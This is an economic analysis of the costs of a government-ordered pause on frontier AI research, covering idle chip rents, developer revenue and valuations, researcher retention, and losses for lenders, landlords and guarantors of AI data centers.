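The advantage of new chips varies with the model they run. Ornn estimated the cost of producing a million tokens at September's rental prices. For an older type of model that uses all its parameters for every token, the cost was 39 cents on the B200, 68 cents on the H100 and about 75 cents on the A100, the oldest of the three chips. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, the A100 was the cheapest at 29 cents, compared with 47 cents for the B200. The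 estimates combine tests run by different companies, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but an old chip can stay competitive at some kinds of work.

Over six years, A100 rents fell by an average of 18% a year. If rent on the hypothetical cluster started at $4 and fell at the same rate, it would be $3.28 in the second year and $1.48 in the sixth. An owner that left the machines idle for the first year would lose about 26% of the rent they could have earned over six years.

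A pause on buying chips could greatly reduce this loss. If no better chips came into use during the idle year, the machines could rent for $4 again and earn the same six years of rent, one year later. They would probably last long enough, since chips often run for seven to nine years. The owner would mainly lose a year's interest on the money, or about 7%.

No real pause would stop progress that completely. Companies would still install chips they had already received, and Nvidia could cut its prices to keep selling, which would also lower the value of older chips. If only one country stopped buying, new chips would go to data centers elsewhere, and many customers could use those data centers instead. MIRI's proposed treaty would come closer to stopping progress, because it would restrict research on more efficient chips as well as training.

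Companies that already own accelerators would fare worst if research paused while everyone kept buying chips. Their machines would lose a major use while new, competing chips kept coming onto the market. Pausing purchases too would spare owners some of that loss, but chip makers would lose the sales.

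## Lost revenue, company value and staff

Whether a developer survives a pause depends more on its revenue from selling models than on what its idle machines could earn. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and OpenAI's was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

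At that pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the roughly $70 billion it must pay suppliers by September 2027. A research pause would leave this income in place, at least at first, but an order to withdraw all of its models would cut off about $5.7 billion a month.

OpenAI has less room to absorb lost revenue. Its losses widened in the third quarter even as sales grew, and it "remains far off from profitability", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Sales then stopped growing. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) put annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at the same level in late November as two months earlier. Growth can stall without a pause, so if OpenAI had a disappointing year during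 one, the pause would not be the only cause.

### What investors pay for

Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). That is about 19 times its yearly revenue. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualized revenue.

A rough calculation shows how much of Anthropic's price depends on the growth investors expect. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year forever and Anthropic kept 15% as profit, its adjusted third-quarter margin according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, investors who wanted a 7% return would pay about $145 billion for that income. If it avoided most of its research costs and kept 50%, they would pay about $485 billion. Expected growth therefore accounts for between 63% and 89% of the price.

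A research pause threatens that larger part. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. An order against AI-driven AI research would forbid such self-improvement at Anthropic and also at its rivals.

### How easily customers can leave

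Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by usage and can stop at any time. Sacra reports that at the end of September the company had $13.8 billion of contracted sales still to come, less than one quarter's revenue. Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers about 65 times that amount.

Many customers also have a second supplier already, so they can move work without finding a new one. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), which uses the payment company's spending data, found that 52% of businesses using Anthropic or OpenAI used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI company. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the share of all businesses paying for both had doubled in a year, to 16%.

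*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), from another payment company, Slash, however, found that only 15.4% of software companies and startups with meaningful spending used both. Slash's sample is smaller and leaves out firms that spend very little, so each result may be right for the customers it covers.

Large customers matter most, since the five biggest provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. One legal software company, Spellbook, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing product. But Anthropic's existing customers now bring in about nine times what they did a year ago, according to Sacra.

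### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government has once forced a developer to withdraw models from sale. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Amazon's researchers used it to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Axios reported that officials gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

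According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, the government let some of its own organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on July 1, with new safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, one of the older models, which the order had never covered.

Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualized revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported that the company brought in more than $11.5 billion that quarter, even though most of the withdrawal fell within it.

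Few businesses seem to have left Anthropic. In June, the share of American businesses paying it rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). But businesses may have spent less. Slash's index of AI spending fell from 782 in May to 474 in June, then rose to 990 in July, when Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 48% to 68%. This is consistent with customers holding back until Fable returned, but Slash warns that a few large bills can move its monthly figures.

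Anthropic has not published a figure for the lost sales, but other data allow a rough estimate. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable 5 made up only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. At that share and July's revenue pace of $65 billion a year, 19 days of Fable sales would come to about $390 million, or around 3% of second-quarter revenue. The loss was probably smaller if customers used Opus 4.8 in the meantime. It could have been larger if the order frightened off new customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

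This evidence is reassuring about losing one new model for three weeks, but it is a poor guide to the effects of a full sales withdrawal. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any business depended on it, and customers could use a slightly weaker model from the same company. If the government withdrew all of the company's models, customers would have to switch to a competitor, provided the order still allowed one to sell.

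### When every developer stops at once

A research pause would leave existing products on the market, and older models sell well. Businesses spent three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5 in July, according to Ramp figures that Willison (2026) lists on his blog. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested in Anthropic, told Hammond that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier". OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter when it twice stopped part of its research, though those pauses were much too short to delay a product for long.

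If the pause covered every developer, customers would also have less reason to switch. In June, a business that wanted something better than Opus 4.8 could look to OpenAI or Google. In a general research pause, neither could release a better model.

Falling prices are the bigger worry. Developers with similar models and thousands of idle machines would try to win customers by charging less, and price cuts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The revenue developers lost this way would be savings for some customers.

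Developers outside the pause could do more damage. Ramp describes open-source models as only a few months behind the best American ones. They have taken little business so far. In July, 6.1% of businesses using AI paid for platforms that offer such models, and in June, 93% of the businesses on those platforms also paid Anthropic. That could change if only Chinese developers kept training. A pause that bound only American companies would therefore put their current income at risk, while a worldwide pause would mainly limit their growth.

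### McCluskey's estimate of the fall in share prices

Peter McCluskey, an investor worried about his own AI shares, built a model in May 2026 to estimate how losing that growth would affect the stock market. In the scenario on his blog, Bayesian Investor, governments decide to act in late 2027 because of job losses and alarming accidents. An international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The limits apply to data centers above a threshold roughly matching the best AI released in 2026.

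McCluskey assumes that a pause cuts spending on training by 90% and slows AI progress to a fifth of its unrestricted speed. In this scenario, other high-performance computing slows by 15%, because regulators cannot perfectly distinguish harmless research from the research they want to stop. Cheaper machines encourage companies to do more serving (running models for users), which offsets some of the lost spending. After the pause, AI progresses at half its unrestricted speed.

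In McCluskey's model, investors value shares mainly by the growth and interest rates they expect. Without a pause, economic growth rises gradually to 30% a year by 2040, and interest rates reach about 11% in 2029. With a pause, rates are about 7%, which helps companies outside AI. McCluskey also assumes a short panic, which worsens when brokers demand money from people who bought shares on credit.

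| Group | Value before the pause ($ trillion) | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3 | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Semiconductor companies | 8 | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| AI applications | 4 | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | 22 | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Other S&P 500 companies | 35 | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| S&P 500 total | 72 | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The immediate fall in share prices would erase $20 trillion in market value. McCluskey includes frontier developers in the S&P 500 total, although OpenAI has no public shares. Leaving these developers out would only reduce the fall to about 26%. Companies outside AI would recover almost completely within a year, while developers and chip makers would hardly recover.

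He then changed one assumption at a time. The middle value in each row is the one behind the table above.

| Assumption | Values tried | Immediate fall in S&P 500 (%) | Immediate fall in hyperscalers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | low, medium, high | 22.5, 27.8, 31.8 | 26.8, 34.1, 40.4 |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training runs | low, medium, high | 22.2, 27.8, 31.2 | 26.3, 34.1, 38.9 |
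| Yearly growth in computing power | 40%, 63% slowing to 40%, 80% | 24.1, 27.8, 30.8 | 29.0, 34.1, 38.4 |
| Speed of progress after the pause, relative to no regulation | 75%, 50%, 30% | 24.5, 27.8, 30.3 | 29.5, 34.1, 37.7 |
| Length of the pause | 1, 2, 4 years | 27.5, 27.8, 29.6 | 33.7, 34.1, 36.7 |
| Easy tasks still left for AI to take over | few, some, many | 27.1, 27.8, 28.4 | 33.2, 34.1, 34.9 |

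The S&P 500 falls by 18.9% if AI matters little to growth and most of its value comes from existing models. It falls by 35.9% if AI's importance to growth and the share of its value that comes from future models are both at the highest levels assumed.

### Why the length of the pause hardly matters in the model

In the model, a four-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by only about two percentage points more than a one-year pause. Investors reprice shares on the day of the order based on what they expect over many years, and in both cases they expect AI to progress at half speed after the pause.

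McCluskey projects that yearly AI revenue will reach $201 trillion in 2040 without a pause. A two-year delay alone would reduce that to $101 trillion, the level otherwise reached in 2038. If progress were also slower after the pause, revenue would reach only $26 trillion.

The 2040 figures also overstate what a delay costs investors, because they still get the income, only later. At 7% interest, income that arrives two years late is worth about 13% less today. In the model, the pause barely reduces income while it lasts. AI revenue falls by 2% in 2028 and grows by 33% in 2029.

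But the length of a pause should probably matter more than McCluskey found. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay would reduce the value of the income by about 7% and a four-year delay by about 24%. The assumptions he lists also leave out developers' fixed costs, which a company might be able to cover for one year but not for four. A developer that goes bankrupt in the third year doesn't benefit from the growth that follows.

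A promise of full-speed development after the pause would probably not prevent most of the damage either. McCluskey did not test a return to full speed, but in the scenario where progress returns to 75% of its unrestricted speed, the S&P 500 still falls by 24.5%, partly because of the panic.

The model's "implied AI sector market cap loss" is a reason for caution about its other outputs, because it is $840 trillion, more than eleven times the value of all the companies in the model. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the percentage falls must depend on other parts of the model.

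### Would investors expect 30% growth?

McCluskey chose 30% growth as a guess at what markets will predict in 2028, and he thinks growth could go higher. If growth rose steadily from 4% in 2027, already a fast rate for the US, to 30% in 2040, the economy would be more than eight times as large by then.

Anthropic's share price implies much less future revenue than McCluskey's scenario without a pause, in which AI revenue grows about 350-fold between 2026 and 2040. If Anthropic kept pace, its yearly revenue would reach about $24 trillion. If it kept a tenth of that as profit and investors in 2040 paid ten times its yearly profit for the company, it would be worth about $5.5 trillion today, discounted at 11% a year. That is more than four times its value in November. Investors either expect far slower growth or think competitors will get most of the money.

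This is compatible with McCluskey's estimates, because he expects AI's power to surprise investors mainly in 2027. But those estimates are for a market that has already risen on much higher hopes. A pause ordered now would prevent growth that share prices mostly don't reflect yet, so they would probably fall by less than he estimates. The same reasoning supports an early pause, before more savers buy shares at prices that assume explosive growth.

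Prices could still fall a long way without such hopes. In the Bank of England's scenario, investors' loss of faith in AI companies was enough to make US shares fall further than in McCluskey's. McCluskey's tables don't include a case where growth stays near its present rate.

### How markets reacted in 2026

The restrictions of 2026 caused no comparable falls. Four days after the government's order in June, Axios reported that the S&P 500 had hit a record amid a "sweeping tech rally", but also warned that the order could harm the industry's long-term finances. Anthropic was still private, so it had no daily share price. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the dispute would hurt the company's future valuation.

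That prediction looks wrong so far. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, before the withdrawal. The company's prospectus warned that the government might do something similar again, but investors still bid the shares up 17% on the first day of trading in November, when US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares rose again on November 30, when the company delayed its next training run.

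These reactions are weak evidence for or against McCluskey's estimates. In each case investors could expect normal development to resume within weeks, whereas most of the loss in his model comes from slower growth over many years. The June order also applied to only one company, so investors who feared for Anthropic could buy shares in its competitors. In a general pause, those competitors would be paused too. The episodes do show that investors don't treat every restriction as the start of a long one, which would matter if a government announced a short pause with a firm end date.

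### Staff who are paid in shares

AI developers pay many of their researchers partly in shares, so a fall in the share price also cuts their pay. Suppose a researcher gets $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in shares. If the shares lost 68.9% of their value, as in McCluskey's model, her yearly pay would fall from $1 million to about $518,000. To make up the difference, the company would have to give her more than three times as many shares, which would dilute its other shareholders' stakes.

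Long-serving staff would be better protected. Anthropic let employees sell shares in February 2026 at a company valuation of about $350 billion. The same fall from its November valuation would leave the company worth about $404 billion, so an employee who received shares before February might still have a profit, while one who joined in November would have lost most of the value of their shares. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day, which left them exposed to a fall in the other 90%.

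Researchers can move quickly. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman. A pause on every developer would make moving to a competitor less attractive, because competitors' shares would fall too and they could not train better models either. Researchers would have more reason to move to finance, robotics or a country outside the pause.

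Contracts would do little to stop staff from leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce almost all non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a competitor. English courts do enforce reasonable ones, but these can only delay a departure, not prevent it. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some staff in Britain away from competitors for up to a year on full pay.

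Immigration rules might even force foreign researchers who lose their jobs to leave the country. In the US, those on H-1B visas usually have up to 60 days to find another employer or leave. A government that wanted to keep them could extend that period for the length of the pause.

A researcher who moves abroad still needs computing power. A country with few advanced chips could offer a good salary but not enough computing power to train a leading model. Researchers who moved would undermine a pause most if a country with plenty of chips stayed out of it, and would have little effect if all the countries with large data centers joined.

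### What earlier halts did to researchers

Even short interruptions in public research funding can drive people away. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied staff in American university laboratories that relied on one major grant from the National Institutes of Health. When the money was more than 30 days late, a worker's chance of having no job in the US rose by three percentage points, or about 40%. About half of those who lost work this way seem to have left the country permanently. Students and junior researchers were affected most.

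Those laboratories had run out of money, whereas a developer in a research pause could keep paying its staff from sales. The study is therefore a better guide to what would happen if products were withdrawn from sale, or if a pause lasted long enough for a developer to run out of cash.

Limits on human embryonic stem cell research are a closer parallel because they restricted a kind of work. In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated that American research in the field then fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in about the first two years. Scientists at leading universities and those who worked with partners abroad drove the recovery.

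That history suggests a field can recover from a restriction, but American stem cell researchers could still use private and state money. AI researchers could not get around a pause by finding another funder. If the order allowed it, some could do safety research or make existing models cheaper to run, and developers would find them easier to keep than staff with nothing to do.

Keeping researchers would also cost much less than keeping the machines. Paying 2,000 researchers $1 million each in cash for a year would cost $2 billion, which is about 3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue and less than the company spends on computing in a month.

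## Which lenders and landlords would take losses

If a developer stopped paying rent during a pause, its landlord's shareholders would lose money before the landlord's lenders did. The lenders would lose only if the landlord's remaining income could not cover its debts. Their losses would then depend on what they could seize and on whether anyone had guaranteed the developer's rent.

The US Federal Reserve took its first close look at this debt in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of 2026 borrowing by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6%. The Fed estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt was outstanding, but it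 could not reliably measure the additional private loans.

Financially strong technology companies owe most of this debt, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊志菁, 2026), a summary of the Fed's findings for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. A pause would have little effect on Microsoft's or Google's ability to repay a bond. The riskier borrowers are young cloud companies, data center developers and special-purpose vehicles, whose income often comes from one or two tenants.

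### What each lender could seize

The Fed estimates that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, a broad figure that includes loans to large technology firms, utilities and private credit funds. Construction loans are among the riskier kinds because an unfinished building earns no rent, though the bank usually has a mortgage on the land and building and a claim on the tenant's lease.

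A bank may have to lend more to limit its loss. Suppose it has lent $2 billion on a site that needs another $1 billion to finish. The site would sell for $0.4 billion unfinished and $1.8 billion finished. If the bank stops lending, it loses $1.6 billion. If it pays to finish the site, it loses $1.2 billion, but it has to lend more during a pause, when it may least want to.

Banks often plan to hold construction loans for only two or three years, because developers typically repay them by selling longer-term bonds once the tenant has moved in. If a pause scared off bond buyers, the banks would be stuck with the loans for longer.

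High-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, carry a higher risk of default and pay more interest. In data center deals, bondholders often have first claim on one site and the rent from it. Private credit funds often lend against accelerators and a customer's contract. Accelerators are weaker security than buildings because they lose value much faster.

Life insurers also hold some of the riskier debt, according to Lichtenberg. Other insurers have sold policies that protect investors in these deals. *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a mix of loans, insurance and payments tied to construction milestones, in which one failure can cause losses for both backers and insurers. Pension funds can lose money through the bond and private credit funds they invest in.

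| Who could lose | What usually secures the claim | Who else might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with construction loans | Land, an unfinished building and the tenant's lease | Often nobody until the building is finished |
| High-yield bondholders | One site and its rent | A hyperscaler, in some deals |
| Private credit funds | Accelerators and a customer's contract | A chip maker or hyperscaler, in some deals |
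| Holders of unsecured neocloud or Oracle bonds | No particular asset | Usually nobody outside the borrower's group |
| Landlords | The lease, and the right to rent the building to someone else | A hyperscaler, in some deals |
| Life insurers and pension funds | Whatever secures the debt they hold | The guarantor of that debt, if there is one |

### CoreWeave and Oracle

Neoclouds owe money to lenders, and developers owe money to neoclouds. According to CoreWeave's filings, some of its loans are made to subsidiaries that own the chips for particular customers. The customer's payments go first toward the subsidiary's costs and its loan, and CoreWeave can use what is left. CoreWeave has also sold unsecured bonds, whose holders have no direct claim on those chips.

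The chip lenders are fairly safe if the customer is Microsoft or Meta, because either company could keep paying through a research pause. A contract with OpenAI is riskier. CoreWeave also has little spare income to cover a customer's missed payments. In the third quarter of 2025, its operating profit was $52 million and its interest expense was $311 million.

Investors have already become more worried about the company. By early November 2026, its shares had fallen about 35% in the year and its bonds had fallen too, according to a Reuters report summarized in The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026).

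Oracle could absorb far larger losses than CoreWeave because it has a large software business that a research pause would not affect, but it has also committed to spending far more. In its filing for the quarter that ended in November 2025, Oracle listed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, worth about $300 billion, runs for only about five years.

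That contract averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire current revenue, so OpenAI needs to grow or raise more money from investors to pay it. A research pause threatens both. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle could rent the machines to other customers, probably for less, but it would still owe its landlords. Oracle's shareholders would bear the first losses, and the landlords and their banks would lose money only if Oracle itself failed to pay.

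### A missed rent payment in Kentucky

Anthropic's lease in Hawesville, Kentucky, shows how lenders' protection can change from year to year. The landlord, TeraWulf, began as a bitcoin miner and expects about $19 billion in rent over 20 years. Skibell (2026), in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, reported local opposition to the site when the companies announced the lease in July.

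TeraWulf plans to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds and put in about $1 billion of its own money to build the site (Faisal, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, 2026). That is a large project for a company with a market value of about $5.8 billion in early November and second-quarter revenue of about $45 million (智东西, *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建*, 2026).

In 2025, a TeraWulf subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75% interest for a site in New York state. At that rate, interest on the new bonds would be $388 million a year, or $97 million a quarter. That is more than twice what the whole company took in during the second quarter. Rent from its other sites should grow, but for now TeraWulf could not pay the new interest from its existing business.

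Google has agreed to pay the rent if Anthropic does not, which makes it easier for TeraWulf to borrow. But this protection depends on when Anthropic stops paying. Faisal reports that Google's backstop starts only when the last data hall is running. It ends once Anthropic has kept a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects to happen in 2028.

| When Anthropic gets into trouble | Rent due | Who would bear the first loss |
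|---|---|---|
| Before late 2027 | None, because TeraWulf has delivered no halls | TeraWulf, then its bondholders if it cannot finish |
| From late 2027 until the last hall is running in 2028 | Rent on finished halls, with no backstop | TeraWulf, then its bondholders |
| While the backstop is in force | Full rent, which Google would pay | Google |
| After Anthropic has held a strong rating for three months | Full rent, with no backstop | TeraWulf, then its bondholders |

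The last row matters most for a pause. If Anthropic earns its credit rating in 2028, Google's backstop would end because Anthropic looked creditworthy. A long government-ordered pause in 2029 could then damage Anthropic's credit when the backstop was no longer in place.

If Anthropic then missed a year's rent, which averages $950 million, TeraWulf would still owe its bondholders $388 million in interest. Renting the site to someone else for 41% of the old rent would cover the interest but not the running costs, and TeraWulf's shareholders would earn nothing. Without a new tenant, TeraWulf would miss the interest payment and the bondholders could try to take the site.

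TeraWulf could sue for the unpaid rent, but US bankruptcy law would limit its claim if Anthropic went bankrupt and gave up the lease. A landlord can claim future rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining lease term, whichever is more, up to three years. With 19 years left on a 20-year lease, TeraWulf could claim about $2.7 billion of the remaining $18 billion in rent. It would then share whatever money was available with Anthropic's other unsecured creditors.

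That limit generally does not protect a solvent guarantor, so Google's promise may be worth much more than Anthropic's. But Google can also leave a lease in some circumstances. In *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, Brinsa (2026) describes a term in the agreement that TeraWulf filed with regulators. During the first six years of coverage, Google must stay in a lease if its TPUs on the site can use at least 50% of the power set aside for Anthropic's machines.

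The test concerns how much power the chips can draw, so leaving them idle should not release Google from its guarantee. Google might be freer to withdraw if a pause discouraged Anthropic from installing the chips at all. Brinsa also argues that guarantees like this one can give the guarantor rights to the computing capacity. If Google ended up paying rent on a building full of its own chips, it could perhaps use them for its own customers, which would make its loss smaller than the rent.

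The bonds could also fall due during a pause. TeraWulf's 2025 bonds run for five years. If the new ones did too, TeraWulf would collect about $3.3 billion in rent by the end of 2031 and pay about $1.9 billion in interest. Even before running costs, that would leave only $1.4 billion toward the $5 billion it owed, so it would have to borrow most of the rest again. A pause in 2031 could therefore bankrupt TeraWulf even if Anthropic had never missed a payment.

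Loan terms can cause a default even earlier. TeraWulf's 2026 short-term loan required it to keep $100 million in cash or similar funds, according to the filing copied by Boardroom Alpha. A borrower that makes every payment on time can still break such a rule, and its lenders can then demand repayment. TeraWulf sold shares in April partly to repay short-term debt, but other lenders use similar rules.

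TeraWulf would now find it harder to sell more shares. It sold shares at $19 each in April, but by November 4 they had fallen to $11.70. They dropped that day even though the company had just announced Google's backstop. Other data center owners' shares fell further that day. Moadel (2026) reported in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* that Cipher Digital was down 18% and IREN 9% at the time of writing.

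### When a chip maker guarantees the debt

The vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic owes about $35 billion. Its lenders have a claim on the chips and on Anthropic's rent, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Bankruptcy law's limit on a landlord's claim applies only to buildings and land, so it would not reduce a claim for rent on chips.

If Anthropic stopped paying while the vehicle still owed the full $35 billion, and the chips sold for $20 billion, the loss would be $15 billion. If the guaranteed lenders have first claim on the chips, Broadcom would pay them $29 billion, take over their claim and recover $20 billion from the sale. Broadcom would lose $9 billion, and the other lenders would lose all $6 billion they put in.

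If all the lenders have an equal claim instead, Broadcom recovers about $16.6 billion and loses $12.4 billion, while the other lenders recover $3.4 billion and lose $2.6 billion. The total loss is the same under either ranking, but with equal claims the lenders without a guarantee lose less than half of their money instead of all of it.

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of IOUs from Anthropic in place of rent, so it might end up lending Anthropic money before any default. This would delay a default but increase the amount a struggling customer owes Broadcom.

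Broadcom could probably survive a $12 billion loss. The greater worry is that its guarantee would cost the most just as a research pause reduced orders for the chips it helps design. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, and it affects other chip makers too. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), GPU makers sometimes promise lenders that used chips will keep a certain value, and own shares in the companies that buy their chips.

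A pause would leave hyperscalers such as Google and Microsoft with more cash to honor their guarantees, because they earn most of their money from things other than training models and could cut their spending on new chips. Those cuts would leave chip makers with less cash to honor theirs.

### Meta's promise in Louisiana

The investors in Meta's Hyperion data center rely on Meta, which has large advertising income and no outside customer to lose. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said it would lease the site for an initial four years, with options to extend. The financing vehicle's $27 billion of debt runs well beyond that initial term, so lenders needed protection in case Meta left before the debt was repaid.

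Meta provided a residual value guarantee, which promises that the site will be worth at least a certain amount during its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site's value has fallen below that amount, Meta pays the vehicle the difference, up to a maximum.

If the guaranteed value is $25 billion when Meta leaves and the site is worth $17 billion, Meta pays $8 billion. If a research pause has cut the site's value to $10 billion, Meta owes $15 billion, unless its maximum payment is lower. The vehicle's shareholders would bear any loss beyond that maximum until their money was gone, and the lenders would bear the rest.

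This protects the lenders well against a short pause, because Meta could keep paying from its advertising revenue. It protects them less well against a pause that lasted decades and left a huge AI data center with few other uses. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the investment firm Pimco had taken about $18 billion of the debt, so one firm's clients could bear much of any loss.

### How lenders became more careful in 2026

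In October 2025, investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for TeraWulf's $3.2 billion bond, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Google's support attracted them even though the bond was rated junk.

A year later, some banks and credit funds were reluctant to finance more AI projects even with guarantees from well-known technology companies, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Culled Criterion. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said investors' books were full after a year of "unbridled enthusiasm" for neoclouds and data centers.

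Lenders still want AI debt, but they are asking weaker borrowers for more protection. The cloud company Nebius gave up on a high-yield bond in October, then borrowed $3.5 billion against assets a few weeks later. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from about $250 billion in 2026.

Investors are also charging hyperscalers more to borrow. Since the start of 2026, the gap between the yields on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds and on government bonds has widened by about 0.5 percentage points, according to Bank of America. It widened by about 0.2 points for strong industrial companies outside AI, so roughly 0.3 points of the increase seem specific to the hyperscalers. Those 0.3 points add about $30 million a year in interest on a $10 billion bond.

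### The Texas construction halt

Texas is a rough test of how a government order affects lenders. An order on August 3 halted grid approvals for data centers, and the state also froze permits on September 21. Bloomberg then reported a delay in the sale of part of a $15 billion loan for an Anthropic-linked site in Hubbard, Texas.

A few banks usually promise the full amount of such a large loan and then sell parts of it to other banks and funds. If buyers hesitate, the first banks keep more of the loan than they wanted and can lend less to the next project. A delayed sale is therefore an early sign of trouble, but not a loss, because the borrower may still be paying on time.

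The halt could have caused the delay by making buyers wonder whether the site would get its power and permits. But lenders were pulling back from AI everywhere. By Parekh's figures, AI companies worldwide sold $90 billion less new debt in September than in June. The Hubbard loan would account for at most a sixth of that fall.

The Texas order might have affected more than one loan by making lenders elsewhere fear that other states would follow. But the permit freeze came too late in September to explain much of that month's fall. The losses in technology shares and the midterm elections that worried lenders in November came later still. A few very large deals can also change one month's total a lot.

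A better test would compare interest rates on similar loans in Texas and other states before and after August 3, separating sites that already had approvals from those that did not. A halt makes approved sites scarcer, so their lenders may be safer, while lenders to unapproved sites may be left with land that nobody can build on. Without that comparison, the Hubbard delay is a plausible effect of the order, but it doesn't show how large the order's effect was.

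The evidence is even weaker for a research pause, which would threaten tenants' income more than landlords' permits. But the Hubbard case shows that banks can find themselves unable to sell a loan long before anyone misses a payment. If the government announced a research pause, the same could happen with every AI loan that banks were trying to sell at the time.

### Why the losses might stay contained

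The biggest companies could absorb large losses. Seven technology firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have promised more than $1 trillion in leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, according to Lichtenberg. These promises put the companies at risk but protect the landlords and lenders who would receive the money.

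The $3 trillion is also a maximum, spread over many years. If it fell due evenly over ten years, the companies would owe $300 billion a year. Forecasts put the 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle above $800 billion. If a research pause led those five companies to halve that spending, they would free $400 billion a year. That is more than the $300 billion due each year, although they could not use all of it to pay existing commitments because some of the spending is already under contract.

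The companies building data centers have less spare cash than they used to, because their AI investment now nearly equals the cash their businesses generate, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). But most could still pay their debts if they stopped building.

Banks also have more capital to absorb losses. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* showed in May that banks' tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, had risen as a share of their assets. In its November report, the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient.

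In the Fed's 2025 stress test, all 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in a hypothetical recession with more than $550 billion of losses. If banks lost 20% of their $1 trillion exposure to AI, an extreme outcome given how much of it is to strong companies, the loss would be $200 billion. Losses on AI loans alone would therefore probably not bring down the banking system. But a pause that also caused a recession would add losses on mortgages and other loans, so the test doesn't prove that banks would be safe.

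The telecom bust of the early 2000s supports the same conclusion. Companies had borrowed heavily to build fiber networks that few people yet used. Investors lost a great deal when borrowers such as WorldCom went bankrupt, but no large American bank failed as a result.
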